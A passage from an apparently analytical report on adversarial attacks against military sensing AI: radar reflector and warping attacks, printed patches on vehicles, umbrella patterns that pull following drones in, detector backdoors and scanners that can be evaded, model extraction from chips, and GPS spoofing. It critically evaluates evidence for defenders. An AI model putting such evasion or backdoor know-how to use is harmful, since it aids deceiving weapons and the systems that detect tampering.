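O(S + R, θ, φ) ≈ O(S, θ, φ) + O(R, θ, φ)

Here *S* is the scene with the vehicle, *R* is the set of reflectors, θ and φ give the radar's viewing direction, and *O* is the process that turns a scene into an image. The first term on the right comes from an archive, so only the second needs simulating. But the sum leaves out signals that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, and the simulation leaves out cases where the vehicle hides a reflector from the radar.

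Previous attacks of this type assumed that the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be. SAIPAS drops that assumption and searches for an arrangement that does the most damage on average over many directions, much like the averaging formula for evasion attacks.

The archive images come from MSTAR, a collection that two US defence research agencies made in the 1990s. It shows ten kinds of vehicle, nearly all of them military, from all sides. The main network under attack, AConvNet, labelled 99.6 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. With white-box access and four reflectors, SAIPAS made the network mislabel 69.1 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly without reflectors. This fooling rate is an average over the ten kinds of vehicle.

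Four reflectors in random positions, again covering every direction, fooled the network only 7.4 per cent of the time. This control serves the same purpose as TNO's noise patch and is the best evidence in the paper. It shows that a few extra bright points have little effect on their own, so the computed arrangement must account for most of the attack's success.

When the attacker knew the direction exactly, the rate rose to as much as 99.2 per cent, but the researchers tested each arrangement on the same image they had used to compute it. According to Lemeire and colleagues, earlier studies generally optimised and tested for a single direction in this way. An attack with a 99 per cent rate in an older paper may therefore be no better than one with a 69 per cent rate in this study.

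Arrangements computed on one network also fooled others, though unevenly. Those computed on AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9 per cent of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Arrangements computed on the other networks were generally less effective when used on a different network. Keeping a model secret is therefore an unreliable defence, although an attacker without the model may also fail.

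Several assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker knows the radar's technical specifications and places each reflector precisely. MSTAR also stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so the researchers had to choose how bright a reflector would look beside a tank. They write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar recognition model. (Ordinary radar jamming and decoys are much older and don't depend on the model.)

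### Two radar attacks from 2026

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has published two further attacks, both less connected to real objects. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which also uses MSTAR, warps the radar image instead of adding anything to it, and warps the background more than the vehicle. With white-box access, SRAW fooled eight networks 78.62 per cent of the time on average, against 74.11 per cent for the best of eight rival methods. A simple one-step method from 2014 reached 69.75 per cent, so more than a decade of refinement has added about nine points.

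SRAW was also meant to make the changes hard to see, and it did this better than any rival by two of three measures of image quality. This may not matter, because Lemeire and colleagues argue that people find radar images hard to read anyway, which gives an attacker less reason to be subtle. Their argument seems right wherever software sorts the images first and nobody looks at the ones it rejects.

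No known object bends a radar image in this way. Zhang and colleagues concede that doing it physically "remains challenging" and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible method.

The more useful finding is that the networks relied more on the surrounding ground than on the vehicle, according to maps of which pixels influenced their answers. All MSTAR images of one kind of vehicle show the same physical scene, so a network can learn the scene along with the vehicle. If that happened here, the way the images were collected may explain both the near-perfect accuracy on unaltered images and part of the weakness under attack. A model trained on varied terrain might be less accurate on unaltered images but also less vulnerable to attack. The same doubt applies to SAIPAS.

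The Fudan group's other attack is the Adversarial Attenuation Patch, which Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tested on ships. Here the model has to find the ships in a larger picture, which is closer to a real search than labelling a vehicle that is already in the middle. The patch darkens part of the ship. It cut the average precision of a YOLOv5 detector from 97.9 per cent to 37.2, while the best older patch cut it to 64.0. (The paper's text gives the starting value as 96.7.)

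The comparison was unfair because the researchers used the correct answers to place their own patch on the ships but placed the older patches at random, so placement probably explains some of the 27-point difference. The researchers also tested only 100 images. The share of ships that the detector missed rose from 4.0 to 41.3 per cent, so it still found nearly six in ten. False alarms rose from about one per 23 images to one per image, which might trouble an analyst more than the missed ships.

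In the experiment, a program subtracted the patch from the finished image. Radio signals add together, so a real transmitter could darken a ship only by cancelling part of its echo. The paper sketches how a jamming signal might do this but doesn't test one.

### Models with a hidden trigger

A backdoored classifier gives a wrong label when the trigger appears. Backdoored detectors can fail in more ways because they also locate objects. *ODPure* (2026) distinguishes between a wrong label on a correct box, a real object that goes undetected, and a detection where there is no object. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), one published attack causes all three at once across the whole scene.

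There is still little research on detectors. *DETOUR* (2026) attributes this to detection being a harder task, and *BadDet+* (2026) describes earlier backdoors for detectors as having limited practical effect. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) applies a backdoor to drones, with the trigger on the landing pad.

Much of the best evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers at NIST and elsewhere trained large numbers of clean and backdoored models. Research teams wrote scanners to tell them apart, and the testers ran those scanners on models that the teams had never seen.

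*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a small number of altered samples can be enough to create a backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that worked by poisoning 0.005 per cent of the training data, or one example in 20,000, but they don't specify the kind of model.

How well a backdoor works depends heavily on its trigger, however. The TrojAI report includes results from a public competition on one image classifier with 16 planted backdoors. Backdoors triggered by a small picture pasted into the image, such as a green star, worked 92 to 98 per cent of the time, while those triggered by an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork or a potted plant, worked 18 to 43 per cent of the time. A weapon's camera records only what is physically in front of it, so the lower range may be the better guide. But the competition used everyday photographs, and an army could paint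 a fixed symbol on its vehicles.

TrojAI's teams settled on two ways to find backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that reliably makes the model fail, and flags the model as suspicious if such a pattern is too easy to find. It is much slower but was arguably more successful.

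A scanner called ODSCAN distinguished backdoored object detectors from clean ones with 94 per cent accuracy in a test on 594 models, about half of them backdoored. Scanners adapted from image classification reached 61 per cent, not much better than guessing. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per model, whereas some older scanners took 50 hours on average.

Fewer than half of the models an army buys would have a backdoor. Suppose that one in 1,000 does, and that the scanner is right 94 per cent of the time for clean and backdoored models alike. Out of 1,000 models, it will probably flag the backdoored one, along with about 60 clean ones. About one alarm in 65 would be correct. The scanner is still useful if somebody has time to examine the 61 flagged models closely, but one alarm is not enough reason to reject a supplier.

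Many of those false alarms would point to real weaknesses, because clean models also learn accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". A weapon's model needs fixing whether or not somebody put the weakness there on purpose.

Attackers can also adapt to the scanners. One of TrojAI's teams designed a way to plant backdoors that evade trigger inversion, by removing the property that makes them easy to find. ODSCAN looks for objects of one class that the model detects as another, and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection* reports that it fails when an attack has no fixed pair of classes. Unreliable backdoors can also be harder to detect. In one round with language models, scanners that had scored perfectly did, in the worst case, roughly no better than random guessing on backdoors that worked less often. In another round, most scanners lost very little accuracy,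 so the effect seems to depend on the task.

Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, according to the report. Existing methods weaken the backdoor, but nobody can be sure that it is gone. A buyer who finds a backdoor would probably do better to retrain the model on data of known origin, if such data exists and there is time.

### Copying a model from its chip

An enemy who captures a drone may want to extract its AI model. If the memory is unencrypted, as in the Russian drones found after the Zaporizhzhia strike, this takes little work. If it is encrypted, the chip's calculations still leave physical traces, such as small changes in power use. Attackers have long used such traces to recover encryption keys. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists power use and electromagnetic emissions as the main physical sources of information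 for extracting a neural network.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked whether an attacker could recover a whole trained model from a leaked signal. Earlier demonstrations had recovered a model's structure, or some of the parameters in its first layers, but the researchers know of none that recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an onboard computer. To find out why, they simulated an attacker who sees the leaked signal without noise.

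Even this attacker needed far more recordings of the chip at work to copy a network than to extract a standard encryption key, which took fewer than ten. A usable copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings, and one with 11 layers took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. Deep layers are harder to copy because their values vary less from one picture to the next, and rounding makes many different parameters look the same. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

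A model that processes 30 pictures a second would get through ten million pictures in about four days, and a laboratory with a captured computer has months. The main protection is that the number needed grows with each extra layer, at least against the methods tested. The models were also small by current standards.

Qaiss and colleagues warn that an enemy can compute evasion attacks on an approximate copy of a model, which takes far less work to make than an exact one. In RAND's tests, secrecy also gave a simple model little protection. Protecting the exact parameters is worthwhile, but it may not prevent evasion attacks.

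### Defences, and attackers who know about them

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against evasion attacks. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' SRAW tests, this lowered the attack's success rate against one network from 82 to 63 per cent, and the rates of the eight rival attacks to between 44 and 50 per cent, so the network was harder to fool but still vulnerable.

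The method can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, cite falls of up to 20 per cent. An enemy can exploit those extra errors without computing anything. The method also needs a lot of data, and a new site for aerial cameras typically provides only hundreds of labelled pictures. An army on a new front may well have the same problem.

ARMOR is an attempt at a version that needs fewer resources. During part of the training, it blacks out everything outside the boxes around the objects and puts random patches on the objects. This should make a model rely less on the background. SRAW exploits that reliance in radar. On aerial pictures of cars, ARMOR raised the model's confidence under attack by up to 0.32 compared with the best earlier defences, and kept it above 0.90 without an attack.

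A higher confidence score, however, adds a detection only if it crosses the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a rise from 0.30 to 0.62 turns a miss into a detection, but the object was already detected in a rise from 0.60 to 0.92. The main tests also used a fixed camera above a street, which gives an easier view than a diving drone's.

Input checks are meant to detect or remove the attack before the image reaches the model. Some mask areas with an unusual amount of detail. Others compress the image to try to destroy the attack pattern. In the SRAW tests, the same compression on the same network cut the success rate of the strongest rival attack from 78 to 40 per cent, but that of SRAW only from 82 to 79 per cent. A developer who had tested only the rival attack would have wrongly concluded that compression about halves the success rate of attacks.

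The attacks in that comparison were not designed to beat compression. Wang and colleagues therefore test against both an attacker who doesn't know about the defence and one who has the defended model and computes the patch against it. They note that attackers have already beaten compression this way, and that new patches can evade a model trained to spot patches. A result against an unaware attacker is still informative, since many real enemies won't know about the defence at first. It should not be the only result, because an army that keeps losing vehicles has a strong incentive to find out why its patches stopped working.

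Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer, but attackers can exceed those limits. Wang and colleagues report that one such defence for detectors fails against several patches or one large patch. Another, randomised smoothing, runs the model on thousands of noisy copies of each picture and combines the answers. Even with only 1,000 copies per picture, processing 30 pictures a second would require 30,000 runs a second, which is unrealistic for a small drone.

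Adding a different kind of sensor seems more promising, because there is no particular reason to expect a pattern computed for a camera to work on radar. None of the three radar papers includes a second sensor, so their success rates are not evidence about a system that has one. How much a second sensor helps also depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose an army can hide a truck from the camera 60 per cent of the time and from the radar 60 per cent of the time, independently. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the truck escapes only when both miss it, which happens 36 per cent of the time. If both sensors must detect the truck, it escapes when either one misses it, which happens 84 per cent of the time.

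Accepting a target when either sensor detects it makes hiding harder, but it also makes decoys more effective because they have to deceive only one sensor. It is also optimistic to assume that the sensors fail independently, since the same cover may affect both. Before counting a second sensor as a defence, a developer has to decide whether missing a hidden target or accepting a decoy matters more for the particular weapon.

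### From a wrong label to a failed attack

A high success rate in simulation shows that a model has a weakness under the stated conditions. With a good control, such as the random reflectors, it also shows that the computed change is responsible for the success. Developers can use such tests to compare two versions of a model long before a field test.

The number is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the danger in the field. A better search might find a stronger attack. On the other hand, a weapon fails because of an altered image only if several things go right for the defender on the ground:

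P(failure) = P(delivery) × P(survival) × P(error) × P(effect)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The change has to be in place when the weapon arrives, survive the sensor and its processing, and cause an error for long enough, and the error has to matter. The experiments above mostly estimate the third factor. If it is 0.69 and the others are, for illustration, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is about 10 per cent.

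Even simple reflectors are hard to put in place. Lemeire and colleagues warn that reflectors at the computed positions might block a vehicle's moving parts or sensors, and that the crew would have to realign them all if the vehicle moved relative to its background. Most of these experiments also insert the change after the sensor has produced its data, so they don't test whether the change would survive sensing. SAIPAS does simulate the radar's processing, but it leaves out rough surfaces and deviations from the aircraft's planned path.

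Movement can help either the radar or the vehicle. A fooling rate of 69 per cent, averaged over all directions, could mean that the vehicle is protected from most directions and exposed from the rest. A radar that sees it from three very different directions would then have a good chance of recognising it at least once. If the three results were independent, the attack would work all three times in only 33 per cent of cases. A weapon that approaches in a straight line keeps nearly the same view, so an attack that works from that direction might protect the vehicle for the whole approach.

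The effect of a wrong label on the mission depends on how the weapon uses the label. SAIPAS and SRAW both count any wrong label as a successful attack. MSTAR includes two Soviet tanks, the T-62 and the T-72, and mistaking one for the other counts as a success even though a missile programmed to attack tanks would still hit the target.

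## Outdoor trials of patterns meant to deceive drones

Outdoor trials test whether a computed pattern still works when it is printed and then filmed in daylight and dusty air. Few researchers have tested printed patterns from the air, and their results seem to contradict each other. None of the trials described here involved a weapon. Patches on a Jeep in the Mojave Desert had no visible effect in any frame. Patches on cars in a street and a car park cut a detector's confidence to between a fifth and three-quarters of its normal level. A printed umbrella drew three consumer drones towards the person holding it.

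### A Jeep in the Mojave

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports the desert trial, the best-known negative result. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues wrote it while working at RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Hartnett and Zhang also wrote the RAND feasibility study, in which they play down computed camouflage, so the two publications are not independent.

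The team hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a property in Kern County, California. They collected 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), in bright sun, with dust and trees sometimes hiding part of the vehicle. They ran the footage through four versions of Faster R-CNN, an object detector from 2015. One version was trained only on everyday photographs. The others were also trained on satellite pictures, aerial pictures of cars, or drone pictures of a military Humvee in the Californian desert.

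In software tests on the Humvee pictures, the smaller of two computed patches cut the matching model's average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71. Average recall, roughly the share of real vehicles that the model finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The model still found almost as many Humvees but also reported objects that weren't there, so the patch worked as a decoy and would have hidden almost nothing.

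The team printed patches on fabric and several kinds of paper, attached some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They found no frames in which a patch worked as intended. The models drew no false boxes on the patches and continued to detect the Jeep, though one model labeled it a "haul truck".

Simple checks narrowed down the cause. Close-up phone pictures of the prints still produced false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the patterns. Patches pasted into the desert footage by software also worked, which ruled out the desert as the problem. But in phone pictures of the Jeep with several printed patches attached, the patches produced no false detections. The researchers suspected lighting and, above all, scale.

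### Forty times too small

The example uses the satellite pictures, in which each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground. A patch 160 pixels wide therefore corresponds to a sheet 160 × 0.3 = 48 metres wide, about ten times the length of a car. The sheet that the team printed and put on the roof was four feet wide, or about 1.2 metres, so the optimisation had computed a pattern for a sheet 40 times as wide.

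The camera's distance adds a second change of scale. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera 122 metres away sees a 1.2-metre sheet as about 10 pixels wide. The trial may have used a different lens. If the printed pattern is 160 pixels wide, each camera pixel averages 16 × 16 = 256 pixels of the pattern, and most of the fine detail disappears even with better ink.

Hartnett and colleagues also showed that a small change of scale can defeat a patch. In one example, shrinking either the patch or the picture behind it to 89.5 per cent of its size completely removed the effect, even with no printing involved. A pattern this sensitive to scale is unlikely to deceive a drone that keeps changing its height.

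This explanation is plausible but unproven. The team trained one patch with random resizing, between half and twice the original size, and it did no better outdoors. That range is tiny compared with a factor of 40, so the failure doesn't rule out scale as the cause, but nobody showed that a correctly scaled patch would have worked. The satellite model was also poor even before any attack, with an average precision of 0.05.

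The team didn't train the other patches for varied viewing conditions, although the attack method includes that option. They also judged some results by eye and tried only one kind of attack. They describe the physical attacks as "entirely ineffective", but don't claim that every physical attack would fail against every overhead detector. The trial shows only that a patch that is very effective in software can have no effect outdoors. How well a more careful attacker would do remains untested.

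### Cars from 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had already reported the opposite. The team, mostly from the University of Adelaide, filmed a side street from a building's tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They attacked YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, with white-box access.

They optimised a separate patch for each site, using hundreds of pictures of that site taken from the same height. The software pasted the patch into the pictures at roughly the size it would have in the real scene, and varied its size, angle and brightness. Only one of the Mojave patches had any of this preparation, the random resizing. They then printed the patterns on coated paper and put sheets a little over a metre long on the roofs of three cars. In the street they also tried long strips on the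 ground around a car.

The main measure was the car's average detection score with the patch divided by its average score without one, so a ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect.

| Site and placement | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Street, strips around the car | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, on the roof | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

With a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.92 is still detected at a ratio of 0.75, which lowers its score to 0.69, but is missed at a ratio of 0.20, which lowers it to 0.18. An average also doesn't show whether the score was low throughout or switched between normal and zero. A tracker could more easily bridge the gaps in detection if the score switched.

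This trial is easy to count twice because *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a 2026 paper by Jung Heum Woo and Eun-Kyu Lee of Incheon National University, presents the same outdoor results as part of its own evaluation. The ratios and the numbers of video frames are identical, and the heading of the results table cites Du and colleagues. The paper's new material is a set of software tests, so the two papers together contain only one outdoor trial.

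### What a random sheet would have done

Like TNO's study of parked aircraft, both papers include random patterns in their software tests to show how much of the effect comes from merely covering the car. The random patterns made detection much worse. In Woo and Lee's tests, a random patch on the roof cut average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and the optimised patch cut it to 6 per cent. The random patch therefore accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost with the optimised one. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but their own figures for the roof don't support this.

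The outdoor trial had no such control, because Du and colleagues filmed cars with computed patches and cars with nothing on them, but no car with a random or blank sheet. The closest substitute is their software result for the same car park, where random patches lowered the score by 51 per cent on average. Outdoors, the printed, computed patches lowered it by 79, 49 and 25 per cent on the three cars. The last two figures are below the average for random patches, so a sheet of random colours might have done just as well on those cars.

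The street results are much harder to dismiss. Random roof patches lowered the score by 29 per cent in software, while the printed patches lowered it by 66 to 80 per cent outdoors, in sun and shade and on both moving and parked cars. The pattern very probably caused some of this drop. But a real sheet also reflects sunlight and casts a shadow, so a software control can't fully replace a printed one.

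The most effective placement also differed between the software and outdoor tests. In software, the strips around the car lowered the score by 81 per cent and the roof patch lowered it by 71 per cent. Outdoors, with the cars parked in the sun, the roof patches lowered the two cars' scores by 75 and 71 per cent, and the strips lowered them by 57 and 25 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in position spoil the strips' effect, while a patch on the roof moves with the car. A developer who printed only the attack that did best in software would have tested the weaker one outdoors and underestimated the danger.

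### A drone that follows a person

In the first two trials, the camera's path didn't depend on the model. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Irvine, used closed-loop tests, in which the model's output moves the drone and so changes the next picture. The targets were camera drones that follow a chosen person at a fixed distance.

A drone that follows a person typically judges distance by the size of the box its tracker draws around them. When the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size. Xie and colleagues printed umbrellas with patterns that made the box shrink to a small area of the umbrella. The drone then responded as if the person had moved away.

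The stopping distance follows from the width of an object in the picture, which is *fs/d* pixels for a real width *s*, a distance *d* and a focal length *f*. The drone starts at distance *d₀* and tries to keep the box at *fs/d₀*. If the tracker switches to a region of width *s′*, the drone will stop where

fs′/d = fs/d₀, so d = d₀ · s′/s.

A box a quarter as wide as the person would bring the drone from 12 metres to 3. To bring it all the way in, the box must keep shrinking as the drone gets closer. Only some of the patterns had this property.

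With white-box access, the reported success rate is 100 per cent, but this depends on the definition of success. One criterion was that the drone ended up within nine metres, close enough to catch it with a net, but starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some runs met this criterion before the attack began. The half-metre criterion is more informative. The patterns designed to keep shrinking the box met it in every run against both trackers tested, and the simpler patterns never did.

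For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand instead of flying it, until the tracking box returned to its original size. This tests the tracker and the geometry, but not the effects of momentum, wind or control delay.

### Three drones from the shop

Xie and colleagues tested three commercial drone models in real flights, without inside knowledge of their software, and flew each model ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started from 12 metres and came within nine metres in 60 per cent of flights and within six metres in 30 per cent, but never crashed. Two lighter drones normally follow from about two metres. Of these, the DJI Neo crashed in 60 per cent of flights and the HoverAir in 80 per cent.

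With only ten flights, the six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent. But the trial had a good control, a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted to it in ten repeated tests. Umbrellas with other computed patterns also failed, even though one had colours similar to those of the successful pattern, so brightness doesn't explain the result.

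Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, and it was one of the simpler ones, without the design used for the half-metre results. The 100 per cent success rate in the white-box tests, where the attacker had inside knowledge, and the 60 to 80 per cent rate on commercial drones therefore come from different attacks. Comparing them does not show how much less often a single attack would succeed without inside knowledge.

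The successful pattern also happened to resemble a standing person, so it was partly an ordinary decoy. In software tests, photographs of the tracked person scored 36 per cent on average, slightly better than the simpler computed patterns (34 per cent) but worse than the more elaborate ones (54 per cent). The photographs did much worse when both the person and the place changed. Xie and colleagues don't report trying a photograph on the commercial drones, so they haven't shown that deceiving those drones requires a computed pattern.

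The range was about 20 metres, which is also the usual limit for consumer drones that follow people. Some patterns still had an effect at 30 or 40 metres, but the team measured this by running a tracker on high-resolution phone video, without flying a drone.

### Can the drone notice?

Xie and colleagues tested three published defences that look for inconsistencies. One examines the shape and movement of the box. It flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 3 per cent after the team redesigned the patterns to avoid it. Another compares the tracker with a separate detector and an estimate of the person's pose. It still raised alarms for 52 per cent of the redesigned attacks, but it also did so for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas, a false alarm rate that would make a drone with this defence of little use in the rain.

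The third defence monitors the drone's own movement for sudden changes. It failed in simulation at every threshold tried, because the attack makes the drone approach smoothly. The researchers know of no adversarial training or certified defence for hardening this kind of tracker. One method that cleans up each picture is too slow for live tracking.

None of these three defences measures the distance to the person independently. Doing so seems the obvious thing to try, since the attack depends on the drone judging distance by the size of a box. A rangefinder or a second camera could show that a person who appeared to be moving away was getting closer. An attacker might deceive that sensor too, but would have to make the two false readings agree. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided crashing because it checks the state of its tracking, which the lighter drones may not do.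 They reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing.

### Why a camera drone is only a partial stand-in for a weapon

FlyTrap pulls a drone closer to the target it is tracking. This is a failure for a camera drone, which is supposed to keep its distance, but not for an attack drone, which is supposed to hit what it follows. If an attack drone's tracker locked onto a small area of an umbrella, the drone could still hit the person underneath. To protect that person, FlyTrap would have to move the tracking box off them entirely or break the lock, and it does neither.

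Distances and speeds in combat also differ from those in the trials. Ukrainian drones may lock on at hundreds of metres, where an umbrella covers only a pixel or two. An attack drone diving at 30 metres per second would cover FlyTrap's 20-metre range in two-thirds of a second, which leaves little time for a gradual effect. It might also carry an infrared camera, which records heat and may not pick up printed colours. And although anyone can buy a consumer drone to practise on, an enemy usually has to recover a wrecked military drone before it can do the same.

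The mechanism does carry over, since a weapon with a basic tracker also steers by whatever the tracker follows. FlyTrap shows that a printed object can exploit this in flight. It also shows that one wrong bounding box can move the vehicle into a position where the next box is wrong too, an effect that a test on stored pictures would miss.

### What could reconcile the results

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Xie and colleagues, commercial drones |
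|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Mostly 122 m | 40 and 60 m | 12 m or about 2 m at the start |
| Pictures used to compute the pattern | Existing collections from elsewhere | The same street or car park | The team's own drone videos |
| Access to the model | White-box and black-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Outdoor control | No patch | No patch | Plain black umbrella |
| Measure | Frames in which the patch visibly worked | Average detection score | Final distance or crash |
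| Result | None | 20 to 75 per cent of normal | 0 to 80 per cent of flights, depending on drone and criterion |

Access to the model can't by itself explain the results in the table. The Mojave team failed despite knowing everything about their models, while the FlyTrap team often succeeded without any knowledge of the commercial software.

Distance probably matters a great deal. Du and colleagues tested two of their cars at both sites, parked in the sun with a patch on the roof. The grey car's ratio rose from 0.25 at 40 metres to 0.51 at 60, and the white car's rose from 0.29 to 0.75. If the effect kept weakening at that rate, little of it would be left at 122 metres. But the two sites also had different cameras, backgrounds and patches, so the comparison is weak evidence at best for an effect of distance.

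The number of situations one pattern has to serve seems just as important. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested this in a simulated city by attacking a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or something else. On 24 views from almost directly above, one printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded 42 per cent of the time, while a new pattern computed for each picture succeeded every time.

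No attacker could print a new pattern for every frame, and the researchers present the second figure only as an upper limit. But Du's patches, each made for one site and one height, were closer to that limit than the Mojave patches were. An army defending a bridge knows the bridge and its surroundings but is much less likely to know the height and angle from which a drone will arrive.

Part of the disagreement may also come from the choice of measure. If a patch lowers a car's score from 0.92 to 0.69, it counts as a success in Du's averages, but a count of missed vehicles, as in the Mojave, would show no effect. In Woo and Lee's software tests, even the direction of the result depended on the measure. Patches trained with simulated weather lowered the detection score less than the other patches did, so Woo and Lee conclude that such training does not help. But the same patches lowered average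 precision more in all three placements.

### Printing, and the newest trial

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because a pattern can lose most of its effect even when the camera is close. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested patches on five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, with the camera half a metre away. For Faster R-CNN, they used the same family of attack as the Mojave team. Average confidence fell from 0.98 without a patch to 0.77 with a patch added by software, but only to 0.93 when an industrial machine printed the same patch, so the printed version kept about a quarter of the effect.

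Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to colour differences and camera noise. They report that 99 per cent of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but successive pictures of an unchanged scene also differed in 78 per cent of their pixels, so the count is a poor measure of how large the differences were.

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid than the requested ones. When they limited the optimisation to colours the printer could produce, the patterns became stronger against some models and weaker against others, for reasons they could not establish. Printing is therefore an obstacle, but an attacker who plans for it may lose little effectiveness.

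Their results for detectors are more reassuring for the weapon's developer. They compared each computed pattern with an ordinary design of the same size and counted only the extra failures. Against four detectors, including YOLOv8, the computed patterns raised the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. The patterns had a far larger effect on some of the models that label pixels, so the two kinds of model need separate conclusions. The patterns also had to look plausible and work on many vehicles, and an attacker who dropped those requirements might do better.

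Finally, the team printed small decals, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal. None of the attacks succeeded. The researchers calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, above the 12.1 per cent they had found in simulation. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that limit corresponds to about 21 attempts without a success. If the true rate were 12.1 per cent, 21 failures in a row would happen about once in 15 such experiments. The trial therefore makes a high success rate unlikely but does not rule out a low one.

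### The missing comparison

None of these trials compared a computed pattern outdoors with the simple alternatives available to an army, such as a camouflage net, a tarpaulin or the tyres that Russian crews laid on their aircraft. Hartnett and colleagues write that a computed attack deserves to be taken seriously only if it does about as well as ordinary camouflage or decoys. They left that comparison for later because their project was limited in scope. It would be more worth making for Du's patches because, unlike Hartnett's, they had an effect.

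A useful trial would film the same vehicle on the same day with a computed pattern, a random pattern, a blank sheet of the same size, ordinary camouflage and no covering. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) proposes blank and random controls for physical tests, and criticises earlier work for presenting isolated successes. To separate the explanations above, the team would also need to film two computed patterns, one made for that site and one for general use, from the same set of heights. The team should report missed vehicles and false detections as well as scores, for several current models.

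The camera's path also matters, and *AdvScene* (2026) points out that fixed pictures don't let a tester vary the route past the same patch. It proposes rebuilding real places in software from photographs and moving a virtual camera through them. That would be a cheap way to choose which approaches to fly, but the result would still depend on how well the software imitates ink, glare and dust.

The most relevant flight path for terminal guidance is a continuous dive. With the same 1,000-pixel camera, a 1.2-metre sheet is about one pixel wide at a kilometre, 12 at 100 metres and 120 at 10 metres. A pattern would have no visible detail when the weapon first locked on. It would then have to work while its width in the image grew a hundredfold, against a tracker that had already recorded the vehicle's appearance. The Mojave team filmed some descents, but with patches that had failed at every height.

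## Controlled tests of navigation under false signals

An enemy can use a painted truck to deceive an attack drone only once the drone has reached the right area, so the enemy may prefer to interfere with its navigation. Researchers have used false satellite signals to send real vehicles off course since 2012. Attacks on visual navigation have still been tested almost entirely in software, although flight tests have shown a good deal about how it fails when no one is attacking it.

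### A drone in New Mexico and a yacht at sea

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and students from the University of Texas at Austin tried to take over a drone at White Sands, New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. From about a kilometre away, they sent false civil GPS signals to the drone, a small hovering helicopter, and repeatedly took control of its navigation, according to UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes the most dramatic case, in which the receiver calculated that the drone was rising straight up, so the drone flew downwards.

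The drone carried other sensors that could have exposed the error. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* lists an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. A Kalman filter, a standard program for combining measurements, merged their readings with the GPS data. The altimeter should have registered the descent, so the filter presumably gave it too little weight, and an extra sensor helps only if the software acts when its readings disagree with GPS.

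A year later, the team tested false GPS signals on a 65-metre yacht off the coast of Italy. From the upper deck, two students aimed faint signals at the ship's antennas, and these slowly overpowered the real ones. No alarm went off, according to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). The navigation display showed the ship slightly off its route, and the crew corrected the course. Each correction took the ship further from the route, until it was sailing a parallel track hundreds of metres away. "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it," Humphreys said, but the electronic chart showed a straight line.

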